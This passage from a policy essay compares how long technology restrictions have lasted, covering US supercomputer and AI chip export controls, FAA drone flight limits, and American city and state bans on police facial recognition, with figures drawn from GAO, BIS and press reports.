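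From 1996 the licence limit depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. Most of the arguments were about a middle group called tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The table shows the limit for tier 3, or the general limit for the years before the tiers existed. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace most of these changes for Congress.

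| Announced or in force | Licence limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) |

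For comparison, an Intel 386, a common desktop chip of the late 1980s, reached about 6 MTOPS. By October 1999, ordinary machines exceeded current or recent export limits. Apple's new desktop computer used a Motorola G4 chip rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit then in force for military users, and Apple boasted in advertisements that the government had classified the computer as a weapon. A server with eight Intel Pentium processors reached 8,983 MTOPS, above the civilian limit of 7,000 that had applied until July.

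Officials raised the limits much faster than ordinary computers improved. They raised the civilian limit 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, doubling it about every six months. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so even a fast one had only about 6% of the speed that required a licence. Falling costs made it necessary to raise the limits, but they don't explain such large increases.

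### What the auditors found

Congress had tried to slow the process. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase by reporting on whether foreign countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new notification level then took effect only after a six-month wait, which Congress later cut to 60 days. A related law required the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to assess each proposed change.

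GAO criticized the justification nearly every time. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that judged the machines uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this and hadn't assessed how countries of concern could use the computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's 1999 justification implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported. American companies and their partners still dominated the market for mid- and high-range machines. The justification also never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms on which it depended. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) again found the reasons for the latest increase inadequate.

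GAO made its most damaging finding in *Export Controls* (2002). The administration had told Congress it was raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because ten companies would be selling 32-processor servers of that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans at all, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. Commerce officials hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability because the industry had already made its case informally.

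GAO was checking the government's reasons, however, and the increases could have been right even if the reasons were poor. The State Department accepted several of the criticisms but argued that controls could no longer work, because countries could link ordinary computers into clusters. The chips and circuit boards for smaller machines were mostly free of controls. But a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Foreign availability was still partly a forecast in 1999, but it was a fact by 2006, which made the State Department's position look stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cites Chinese clusters, built from commodity parts, that had reached the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

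The 2006 rule also replaced the MTOPS formula. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, acknowledged that the old formula overstated the scientific power of cheap chips by up to a factor of two, because it counted short operations meant for video and sound. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, with a weight of 0.9 for the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers and 0.3 for other processors. A limit of 0.75 therefore corresponded to about 0.8 trillion operations a second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on an ordinary cluster. The weighting allowed officials to decontrol common hardware while keeping the limit tight on machines that were still hard to copy. Even so, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report had again not fully met the three requirements of the 1997 law.

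### Did the computer controls prevent anything?

For most buyers in tier 3 countries, the export controls of the late 1990s were closer to a registration system than a ban. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the US government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to these countries, including 1,924 to China. GAO found that only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence. The rest were approved after companies notified the government and no agency objected.

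The controls also had trouble stopping the buyers they were meant to stop. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia, after the US had refused several sales, evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Getting them moved to a commercial centre took two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Chinese military institute had to return a Sun computer that a Hong Kong distributor had sold without a licence. Officials discovered these cases, but there may have been others. By 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported machines, some of which were no longer fast enough to be worth inspecting.

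A deeper problem was that the limit rose with the market and stopped reflecting the danger. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. From 1994, the US allowed exports of faster machines without a licence. In 1999 the administration told Congress that it couldn't identify any speed below which computers had no significant military use. It set the new limits by what it thought it could control. In the Federal Register (2000), it likewise defended 28,000 MTOPS as "a realistic and enforceable control level".

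Still, the law remained in force after losing much of its support. In January 2001 President Clinton called for an end to controls on computer hardware, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. The House rejected repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The US still controls exports of the fastest computers, though the limit is now higher. But each limit kept a given level of computing power from tier 3 countries for only a few years, and in 2000 for only a few months.

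### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and generally presumed that it would refuse. The main measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. The rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

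Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop companies getting around the limit by selling many small chips. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It also required notification for some chips just below the limit (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The limit was already affecting consumer goods. Nvidia's best gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. It also designed the H20, a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory, which made it good at running AI models.

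The next revision was the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled the weights, or parameters, of some closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply. That same month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it. The rule was legally in force for about 22 months but had practical effect for almost none of that time.

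The China controls loosened too. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further. Applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now get case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2022 limit, high enough to include Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Sellers must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory and can send China no more than half as many as they ship to US customers. Judged by whether an ordinary applicant can get permission, the change moved the H200 part of the way from a ban to a licence requirement.

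In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in late October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. Because the Chinese government is now blocking some of the same trade, the number of chips reaching Chinese companies is a poor measure of how well the American controls work.

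Other chips reached China without permission. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these included restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would equal roughly a million H100s, the generation after the A100, counting the power for their servers and cooling. The estimate relies on one firm's data, but even a fraction of that amount would mean large-scale evasion.

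Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The limit applies across linked data centres, so operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might pass advanced chips on to China, the rule also requires licences for sending them to those countries, with an exclusion for American companies.

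Congress may go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills had not become law as of 4 December.

The AI chip controls are just over four years old and so far have not followed the pattern of the computer controls. The government has raised the ceiling for permitted sales once, while repeatedly extending the rules to more countries and ways of getting access. It can do this partly because the rules cover the chips themselves. In the 1990s a country could buy uncontrolled processors and link them into a cluster, but today the processors are the scarce part, and Nvidia relies on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make its best ones. Encryption had no similar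 chokepoint, since a finished product could cross a border as a file or a book.

It may not last. The January rule allows China a chip about one generation behind the best, and if officials keep to that principle, they will have to raise the ceiling with each new generation, as their predecessors did with MTOPS. Foreign availability is also growing. Chinese-made chips already led their home market by August 2026 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The controls probably helped those manufacturers by keeping out their strongest competitor, and Beijing's import limits now do the same.

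## How long have limits on drone flight held?

The United States has banned particular kinds of drone flight, but never drones outright. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, imposed these bans and has lifted most of them one at a time. The most important remaining restriction requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. This limits machine autonomy, because even a drone that can fly itself needs a person to watch it.

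| Kind of flight | Ban began | First exceptions | General permission | Legal life by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For business | February 2007 | September 2014 | August 2016 | 9.5 years |
| At night | August 2016 | 2016 | April 2021 | 4.6 years |
| Over people | August 2016 | 2016 | April 2021, for some drones | 4.6 years |
| Beyond the pilot's sight | August 2016 | 2016 | None yet | Over 10 years, still in force |

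The start dates in the last three rows are debatable. Before August 2016 almost all business flights were illegal, including those at night. In 2007 the FAA already expected the pilot or an observer to stay within about a mile of a government drone. Counted from then, the line-of-sight rule is nearly twenty years old.

### The ban on flying for business

The FAA announced the first ban in a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority, and the kind depended on who was flying. Government agencies applied for certificates, and the FAA had issued more than 50 in two years. Companies could get only experimental certificates, which didn't allow them to fly for pay. Hobbyists could rely on a 1981 circular in which the FAA asked them to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators. The FAA knew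 that some businesses had also been relying on the circular, and it used the notice to tell them to stop.

It was unclear whether the FAA could enforce this limit. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker was paid to fly a powered glider with a camera around the University of Virginia. The glider weighed five pounds, according to Jones Day's *Administrator v. Pirker* (2014). The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. In 2013 the agency sought a $10,000 penalty.

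Pirker argued that the 2007 notice wasn't binding. The FAA replied that its rule against careless or reckless flying applied to all aircraft even if the notice wasn't binding, as Hogan Lovells (2014) recounts. In March 2014 a judge threw out the penalty, reasoning that if a model plane counted as an aircraft, the FAA could also regulate paper planes and balsa gliders. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed that ruling in November. In NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board held that an aircraft is any device used for flight and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. Pirker settled for $1,100 before the hearing.

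The FAA therefore won the power to punish dangerous drone flights, but the case never established that it could punish safe flights just because they were commercial. Companies with lawyers and insurers mostly obeyed the notice anyway. Some may have been obeying a ban with no legal force, like the inventors who stayed away from sawmills in England.

In 2012, Congress told the FAA to allow commercial drones by September 2015. The agency began granting exemptions in September 2014, first to six film and television companies, and had granted more than 5,000 by the time its general rule was ready. That rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, according to the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). It allowed anyone who passed a written test to fly a drone of up to 55 pounds for business.

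### Prices and fleet size

Drones became a consumer product while the commercial ban was in force. In 2007 the FAA knew of some 50 American companies, universities and government bodies that were developing about 155 drone designs. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly and cost $679. DJI's cheapest camera drone cost $399 in 2019 and $199 in 2024, and the 2024 model could follow its owner without a controller.

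Congress acted a year before the Phantom went on sale, so cheap drones can't have started the push for legalisation. But they made the ban look odd, because a hobbyist could photograph a house with a Phantom, while an estate agent who did the same to sell it was breaking the FAA's rules.

At the end of 2016, four months after the ban ended, the FAA estimated that Americans owned 1.1 million recreational drones and 42,000 commercial ones. Two years later the commercial fleet had reached about 277,000. Such fast growth suggests the ban had held back a lot of business, although some of the new registrations probably came from people who had already been flying illegally. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA expected more than a million commercial drones and 1.87 million recreational ones by the end of 2025.

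### Waivers as a release valve

Part 107 kept drones below 400 feet, in daylight, within the pilot's sight and away from people who weren't involved in the flight. But it also let pilots apply for a waiver, which sets aside one of these limits if the applicant can show that the flight will be safe. An industry association counted the waivers granted by April 2020, and DroneDJ's *FAA has granted over 4,000 Part 107 waivers, most for night flights* gives the breakdown:

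- Night flights: 3,810
- Flights over people: 125
- Flights beyond the pilot's sight: 53
- More than one drone per pilot: 53
- Flights from a moving vehicle or aircraft: 4

Many waivers went to small businesses that photographed property or inspected infrastructure. First responders made up 19% of the organisations named on waivers, and they mostly wanted to search for people or fight fires at night.

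The FAA gave so many ordinary applicants permission to fly at night that the ban had in effect become a licence requirement well before 2021. The 4.6 years it was law therefore overstate how long it prevented night flights. The waivers also reduced the pressure on the FAA to change the rule quickly, while giving it evidence about what happened when people flew at night. When the FAA proposed in 2019 to open night flight to everyone, it had received no reports of accidents under the waivers.

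The 2021 amendment, which the law firm Knobbe Martens summarises, allowed flights at night and some flights over people. Night flights required only some extra pilot training and a light visible from three miles. For flights over people, drones heavier than 250 grams had to pass tests of how badly they would injure somebody they fell on. Manufacturers were slow to submit test results, so for most drones the ban continued in practice after the rule changed. AgEagle announced the first approval in one of the heavier classes in October 2022, eighteen months after the change.

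Flights beyond the pilot's sight remained the exception. GAO reports over 1,000 waivers for them by December 2025, about one for every thousand commercial drones. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one waiver can cover a company's whole fleet and delivery firms often use other kinds of approval. Still, the FAA called case-by-case approval cumbersome when proposing to replace it.

### How many pilots obey?

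Pilots can break the line-of-sight rule at no extra cost. Many consumer drones can send back video from more than six miles away, and a small drone is hard to see at half a mile. In the compliance model, *C* is already zero, so only the expected penalty and the pilot's own scruples discourage violations.

The expected fine for breaking drone rules is very small. Between October 2022 and June 2024, the FAA proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people for drone violations. That is about $195,000 a year, or seven cents per drone in a fleet of nearly three million. Even if only one drone in a hundred broke the rules, the expected fine would be about $7 a year for each drone that did. The agency also sends warnings and suspends pilots' certificates, and a suspension matters more to someone who flies for a living. It occasionally pursues a big case. In 2015 it sought $1.9 million from SkyPan,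 an aerial photography company, over 65 flights above Chicago and New York, and settled for $200,000.

Measurements of compliance are scarce. In 2018 Ryan Wallace and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University reported that a receiver they had set up near the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida, detected 192 flights by 73 DJI drones in 13 days. About a fifth of the flights went above the FAA's altitude ceiling for the location. The rest stayed within it, although almost none of the pilots could have expected a fine. But the study covered only one site and one brand of drone, and altitude is easier to keep track of than distance because the controller displays it and the software can cap it.

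Reports from pilots of other aircraft are more common but less reliable. The FAA receives more than 100 a month about drones near airports. In 2015 the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' group, read 764 such reports and found that only 27 explicitly described a near miss. The group had an interest in finding few, but a pilot passing at 150 miles an hour can easily mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone.

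No comparable figures exist for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so nobody knows how well hobbyists follow the most important of these rules, though some clearly break it. In January 2025 a man launched a drone from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the Palisades wildfire, flew it about a mile and a half and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting plane and tore a hole in the wing. Companies are easier to hold to the rule because a delivery service has to advertise, which makes it hard to hide.

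### Registration, Remote ID and built-in limits

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners to register drones weighing more than 250 grams, to make violators easier to find. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, because a 2012 law had barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored it that December. In 2019 DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. DJI designed it to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the export-control threshold, but the drone's lower weight also benefited the public because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls.

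A registration number is of little use while the drone is in the air. Remote ID, which the FAA has enforced since March 2024, requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity, their position, and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. In the compliance model this should raise *p*, but only if someone monitors the broadcasts, and GAO found in 2024 that the police forces it interviewed knew little about using the system. Drones of 250 grams or less that people fly for fun don't have to broadcast.

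For years DJI's software probably prevented more violations than the FAA did. From 2013 the company programmed its drones not to take off near major airports. After a Phantom crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, it blocked flights in central Washington within days. The FAA had not required either restriction. Because DJI made most of the drones that Americans flew, its software limited where most hobbyists could fly, although owners could unlock many of the zones and some bought hacks to unlock the rest.

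In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, saying that responsibility belonged with the operator. The limit had depended on DJI's goodwill and lasted about eleven years, and it ended without any change in the law. The FAA recorded 411 drone reports near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up from 327 in the same quarter of 2024. The software change may have contributed to the increase, but so may a scare in December 2024 about mysterious lights over New Jersey, which had many people looking for drones.

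### Limits tied to a place

Some of the most durable limits cover small areas. GAO lists restrictions around airports, security-sensitive sites, stadiums during certain events, and Washington, D.C. The National Park Service told its superintendents in June 2014 to ban drones, and the ban lasted more than a decade while the FAA opened much of the remaining airspace to them. The ban applies to launching, landing or operating a drone from park land, so rangers can enforce it by finding the operator. A photographer who wants to use a drone can usually go somewhere else, so few people have a strong reason to seek repeal.

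The airport limits are still in place, but they have loosened. Since 2018, drone pilots across the country have been able to request access to controlled airspace through an app, which approves flights below a preset ceiling within seconds. The restriction is now an automated licence in most of the airspace around an airport, but it remains a ban close to the runways, where the ceiling is often zero and a collision is most likely. The limits may loosen further, as an FAA programme called BEYOND Phase 2 will examine drone flights at airports and in controlled airspace (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026).

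### The line-of-sight rule today

In 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The agency missed the September 2024 deadline for proposing the rule, known as Part 108, and published the proposal on 7 August 2025. An executive order had called for a final rule by about March or April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Instead, the FAA reopened public comments for two weeks on 28 January 2026. The White House has been reviewing the final version since 10 July, and the law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it. The FAA had not done so by 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

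The main dispute is over which aircraft must yield. Drones currently have to yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position would generally have to yield to the drone, except in busy controlled airspace, during take-offs and landings, and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Balloonists and crop-dusting pilots objected that they would have to avoid small drones they couldn't see.

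The FAA generally forbids drones from broadcasting their positions on the system that crewed aircraft use, although this would be the obvious way to help keep the two apart. One reason, according to GAO, is that there could be enough drones to saturate the frequencies. Falling prices usually weaken a ban, but the size of the drone fleet has made the limit on flights beyond the pilot's sight harder to lift. Large numbers of cheap drones increase demand for these flights, but also make it harder to keep drones clear of other aircraft.

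### When does a person stop watching?

Under Part 107, a company can use an autopilot for an entire flight, provided that somebody keeps the drone in view and can take over. This requirement limits autonomy mainly by making it expensive. If every drone needs its own watcher, a delivery costs at least that person's wages for the length of the flight, however cheap the aircraft becomes. So companies would gain more from repealing the requirement as drones get better at flying themselves.

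The FAA's proposed Part 108 would no longer require a person to keep the drone in sight. The FAA explains that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). The company operating the drones would take over most of the pilot's legal responsibility. It would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for safety, and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary (FAA, *BVLOS Fact Sheet*). Neither job would require a pilot's certificate.

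By DroneXL's reading, however, an operator would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. If the FAA accepted a design whose instructions didn't, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. One coordinator could also supervise several aircraft if the manufacturer allowed it, though the FAA says it would evaluate such proposals case by case. In practice, whether a person has to watch would come to depend on the approval of each design instead of a general rule.

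The proposal would forbid hand-flying, after a decade in which the rules required human attention. Coordinators could give simple commands, such as a new altitude or heading, but they couldn't fly the aircraft with a joystick. DLA Piper reports that operators told the FAA this would remove a safety backstop and force businesses that depend on skilled pilots to stop flying. The FAA's approach makes sense if most accidents would come from people taking over badly, but it is dangerous if most would come from software failing in situations its designers hadn't foreseen.

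Other limits would remain. Operators would need approval for each area they wanted to fly in, and couldn't fly over concerts, sports events or crowded parks. A group of operators complained that the area approvals would amount to another waiver system. The FAA plans to stop issuing new line-of-sight waivers under Part 107, so a small firm that flies by hand could find it harder to get permission after the ban ends than before.

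### How Europe draws the line

The European Union has sorted drone flights by risk since 31 December 2020. Low-risk flights, in the "open" category, need no permission, but the drone must stay within the pilot's sight and generally below 120 metres. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually fall in the "specific" category, for which the operator must assess the risks and apply for authorisation. Since 2024, operators have been able to make some of these flights after just filing a declaration. For example, they can fly a drone up to two kilometres away over a controlled, sparsely populated area with observers watching the airspace. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, need certification much like that of ordinary aircraft.

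Europe has licensed drone flights beyond the pilot's sight for almost six years, while the United States has kept a ban with waivers. The EU also limits autonomy. Its law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, and the open category excludes such flights even when the drone stays in view.

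## How long have bans on facial recognition lasted?

Of the twelve bans on facial recognition compared below, four ended within three years, and the other eight appear to be still in force after more than five. San Francisco passed the first citywide ban in May 2019. American bans mostly restrict the police of the city or state that adopted them, so the likely offenders and the enforcers both work for the government. A surviving ban hasn't always kept police from using the technology, because officers in several cities with bans have had other agencies run searches for them.

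### Searching a photo and scanning a crowd

Police usually start with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. As the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) explains, the software detects the face, converts its features into a mathematical template, and compares that template with the faces in a database. It scores each comparison for similarity, and the officer looks at the closest matches. Live scanning checks far more people because it makes the same comparison for everyone who walks past a camera. It alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. If a camera scanned 50,000 passers-by a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, officers would get five false alerts daily.

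Facial recognition was already cheap when the bans began. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon had paid Amazon about $700 to load its mugshots and was paying about $7 a month for searches. Clearview AI, which copied billions of photos from websites and social media, gave officers 30-day free trials and sold licences for as little as $2,000 a year. BuzzFeed News later found that employees of 1,803 public agencies had used or tested Clearview by February 2020, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge.

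Some companies accept photos as payment for their software. In 2025, Milwaukee's police wanted to give Biometrica 2.5 million booking photos in exchange for its software, Morales and Gutierrez report in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*. The ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group that opposed the deal, says the police would have received two "free" licences. City councils often learn about new surveillance tools through budget votes, and a department that pays nothing may not need one.

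### Twelve American bans

The table gives the date of the council vote for every city except Baltimore. For Baltimore and the states, it gives the date the ban took effect.

| Place | Start | Who or what it covers | Notable enforcement clause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments | Residents can seek a court order after 30 days' notice | In force |
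| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | City departments | Residents can sue | No known repeal |
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | City departments | Residents can sue for damages | No known repeal |
| California | January 2020 | Police body cameras | Anyone can seek a court order | Expired 1 January 2023 |
| Boston | June 2020 | City departments | The city must delete face data obtained unlawfully | In force |
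| Portland, Maine | August 2020 | City departments | Residents can sue for at least $1,000 | No known repeal |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City departments and businesses open to the public | People can sue businesses for $1,000 a day | In force |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Police | – | In force, with an exception added in 2021 |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | City police | – | Reversed July 2022 |
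| Minneapolis | February 2021 | City departments | – | In force |
| Virginia | July 2021 | Local and campus police | – | Replaced July 2022 |
| Baltimore | September 2021 | Businesses, residents and city agencies other than the police | Fine of up to $1,000 or 12 months in jail | Expired 31 December 2022 |

Eleven of the twelve bans (92%) lasted longer than one year. Eight (67%) lasted longer than three years, and the same eight have now lasted longer than five. Every ban began more than five years ago, so these shares need no correction for right-censoring. The evidence that the eight are still in force is uneven. The Congressional Research Service listed Vermont, Boston and Portland, Oregon, in May 2026, and Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a campaign site, also lists San Francisco and Minneapolis. For the other three, the only evidence is that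 there is no known repeal.

The table probably makes bans look shorter-lived than they are, because it includes the best-known bans that ended but leaves out many smaller cities that kept theirs. In 2024 an industry association counted 21 cities and counties with bans, plus Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. If all 22 bans were then in force and only the four in the table had ended, 85% had survived. Some narrower bans are older, such as Oregon's, which has forbidden police to use facial recognition on body-camera footage since 2015.

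Two of the four bans that ended had sunset clauses, so their supporters had to win a second vote to keep them. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras expired after a bill to extend it failed in 2022. Baltimore's council let its ban lapse after sixteen months.

Virginia's legislature replaced its ban after a year with a law that let local police use approved software for listed purposes. The software had to score at least 98% on a federal accuracy test, and police couldn't treat a match alone as grounds for an arrest. In 2021, Vermont let police use facial recognition to investigate the sexual exploitation of children but kept the rest of its ban.

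San Francisco had to add an exception to its facial recognition ban within months, because the ban technically covered city-owned iPhones that unlock when they recognise their user's face. The Congressional Research Service warns Congress that a broad definition of facial recognition can cover people unlocking their phones.

California's short moratorium changed what police did. Officers around San Diego had used about 1,300 phones and tablets to identify people in the street, and had made more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018. The regional agency that ran the programme shut it down as the moratorium took effect.

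### How New Orleans reversed its ban

New Orleans adopted its ban a month after the local news site The Lens reported that police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). Nineteen months later, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition*, 2022). Council members had planned to require a judge's approval for each search, but they dropped that requirement after judges said they wanted to know more about the technology first (The Lens, *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

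New Orleans police made little use of the searches that the 2022 ordinance allowed. Politico reported in 2023 that they had requested 19 in about ten months, leading to one arrest. They were meanwhile getting much more help from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with its own camera network. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, counts more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the network, which sent officers live alerts when someone on its watchlist walked past. Agaro calls this a clear violation of the ordinance, which allowed searches only in specific cases.

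The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to legalise them. She cited the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January and a jailbreak in May, after which Project NOLA's cameras helped track one of the escapees. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that state police and federal agencies continued to receive alerts. The council considered a law endorsing the system but refused to pass it, according to the ACLU.

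The city has ended its general ban but kept a ban on live scanning. How long each ban has legally been in force is a poor guide to what officers were doing. They used facial recognition before 2020 while denying it, and they received live alerts for years after an ordinance had prohibited them.

### Asking another agency to search

A city's ban may not stop an officer from asking police in another town to run a photo through facial recognition. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 bans, and officials in six of the cities said loopholes let police use the results of searches run by others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software that another government body operates. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could accept matches from businesses, while police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept them from other agencies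 but not from businesses.

Police may be wrong about some of these loopholes. The chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said that officers could use matches from both agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the ordinance forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition and contains no such exception. The Markup's figure of six in 17 also includes cities where police believed they could get results this way, whether or not they had done so.

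The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had asked a neighbouring department for facial recognition searches at least 13 times since the city restricted the technology in 2020. Some of the requests led to arrests. According to Biometric Update, Austin police contacted an officer in Leander, a suburb half an hour away, who ran the photos through Clearview and usually emailed back the results. Austin's rule covers information obtained from facial recognition as well as the software itself, with exceptions. Clearview forbids customers to share their accounts, but at the time it didn't stop them from sharing results.

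San Francisco's police had outsourced at least five searches, some to a regional intelligence centre and others to police in nearby Daly City. The Post reported that none succeeded. The Markup describes an earlier gun case in which the regional centre did send back a name. San Francisco police said several officers had already recognised the man, and promised not to use such identifications in future. The centre's director said that the city's ban did not cover the centre, and that it would run a search whenever it received a request.

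Thirteen and five searches are few for large cities. Ban the Scan says New York's police ran more than 22,000 face searches between 2016 and 2019. Austin has about a ninth of New York's population, so the same rate there would have produced roughly 2,500 searches in four years. Even if the true number of searches in Austin were twenty times the recorded number, the ban would have prevented about 90% of those 2,500.

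Milwaukee's experience suggests that estimate is too generous. Its police were not under a ban before 2026, but they had no software of their own, and the ACLU learned of only 18 investigations in which they had someone else run a search for them. Departments without a licence may search much less even when no ban applies. If so, these bans have worked mainly by preventing cities from buying software. A council can enforce that fairly easily because a contract leaves a paper trail, whereas searches run by others leave much less of one. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

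### Does it help if residents can sue?

A right to sue lets people enforce a ban even when the city doesn't want to. Of the six bans in the table that clearly include one, five appear to be still in force. The sixth, California's, ended on the date the legislature had set. Vermont and Virginia gave people no such right, and one of their bans survives while the other lasted a year. These are too few bans to show much, and councils worried enough about surveillance to invite lawsuits against their own city are probably less likely to repeal a ban anyway.

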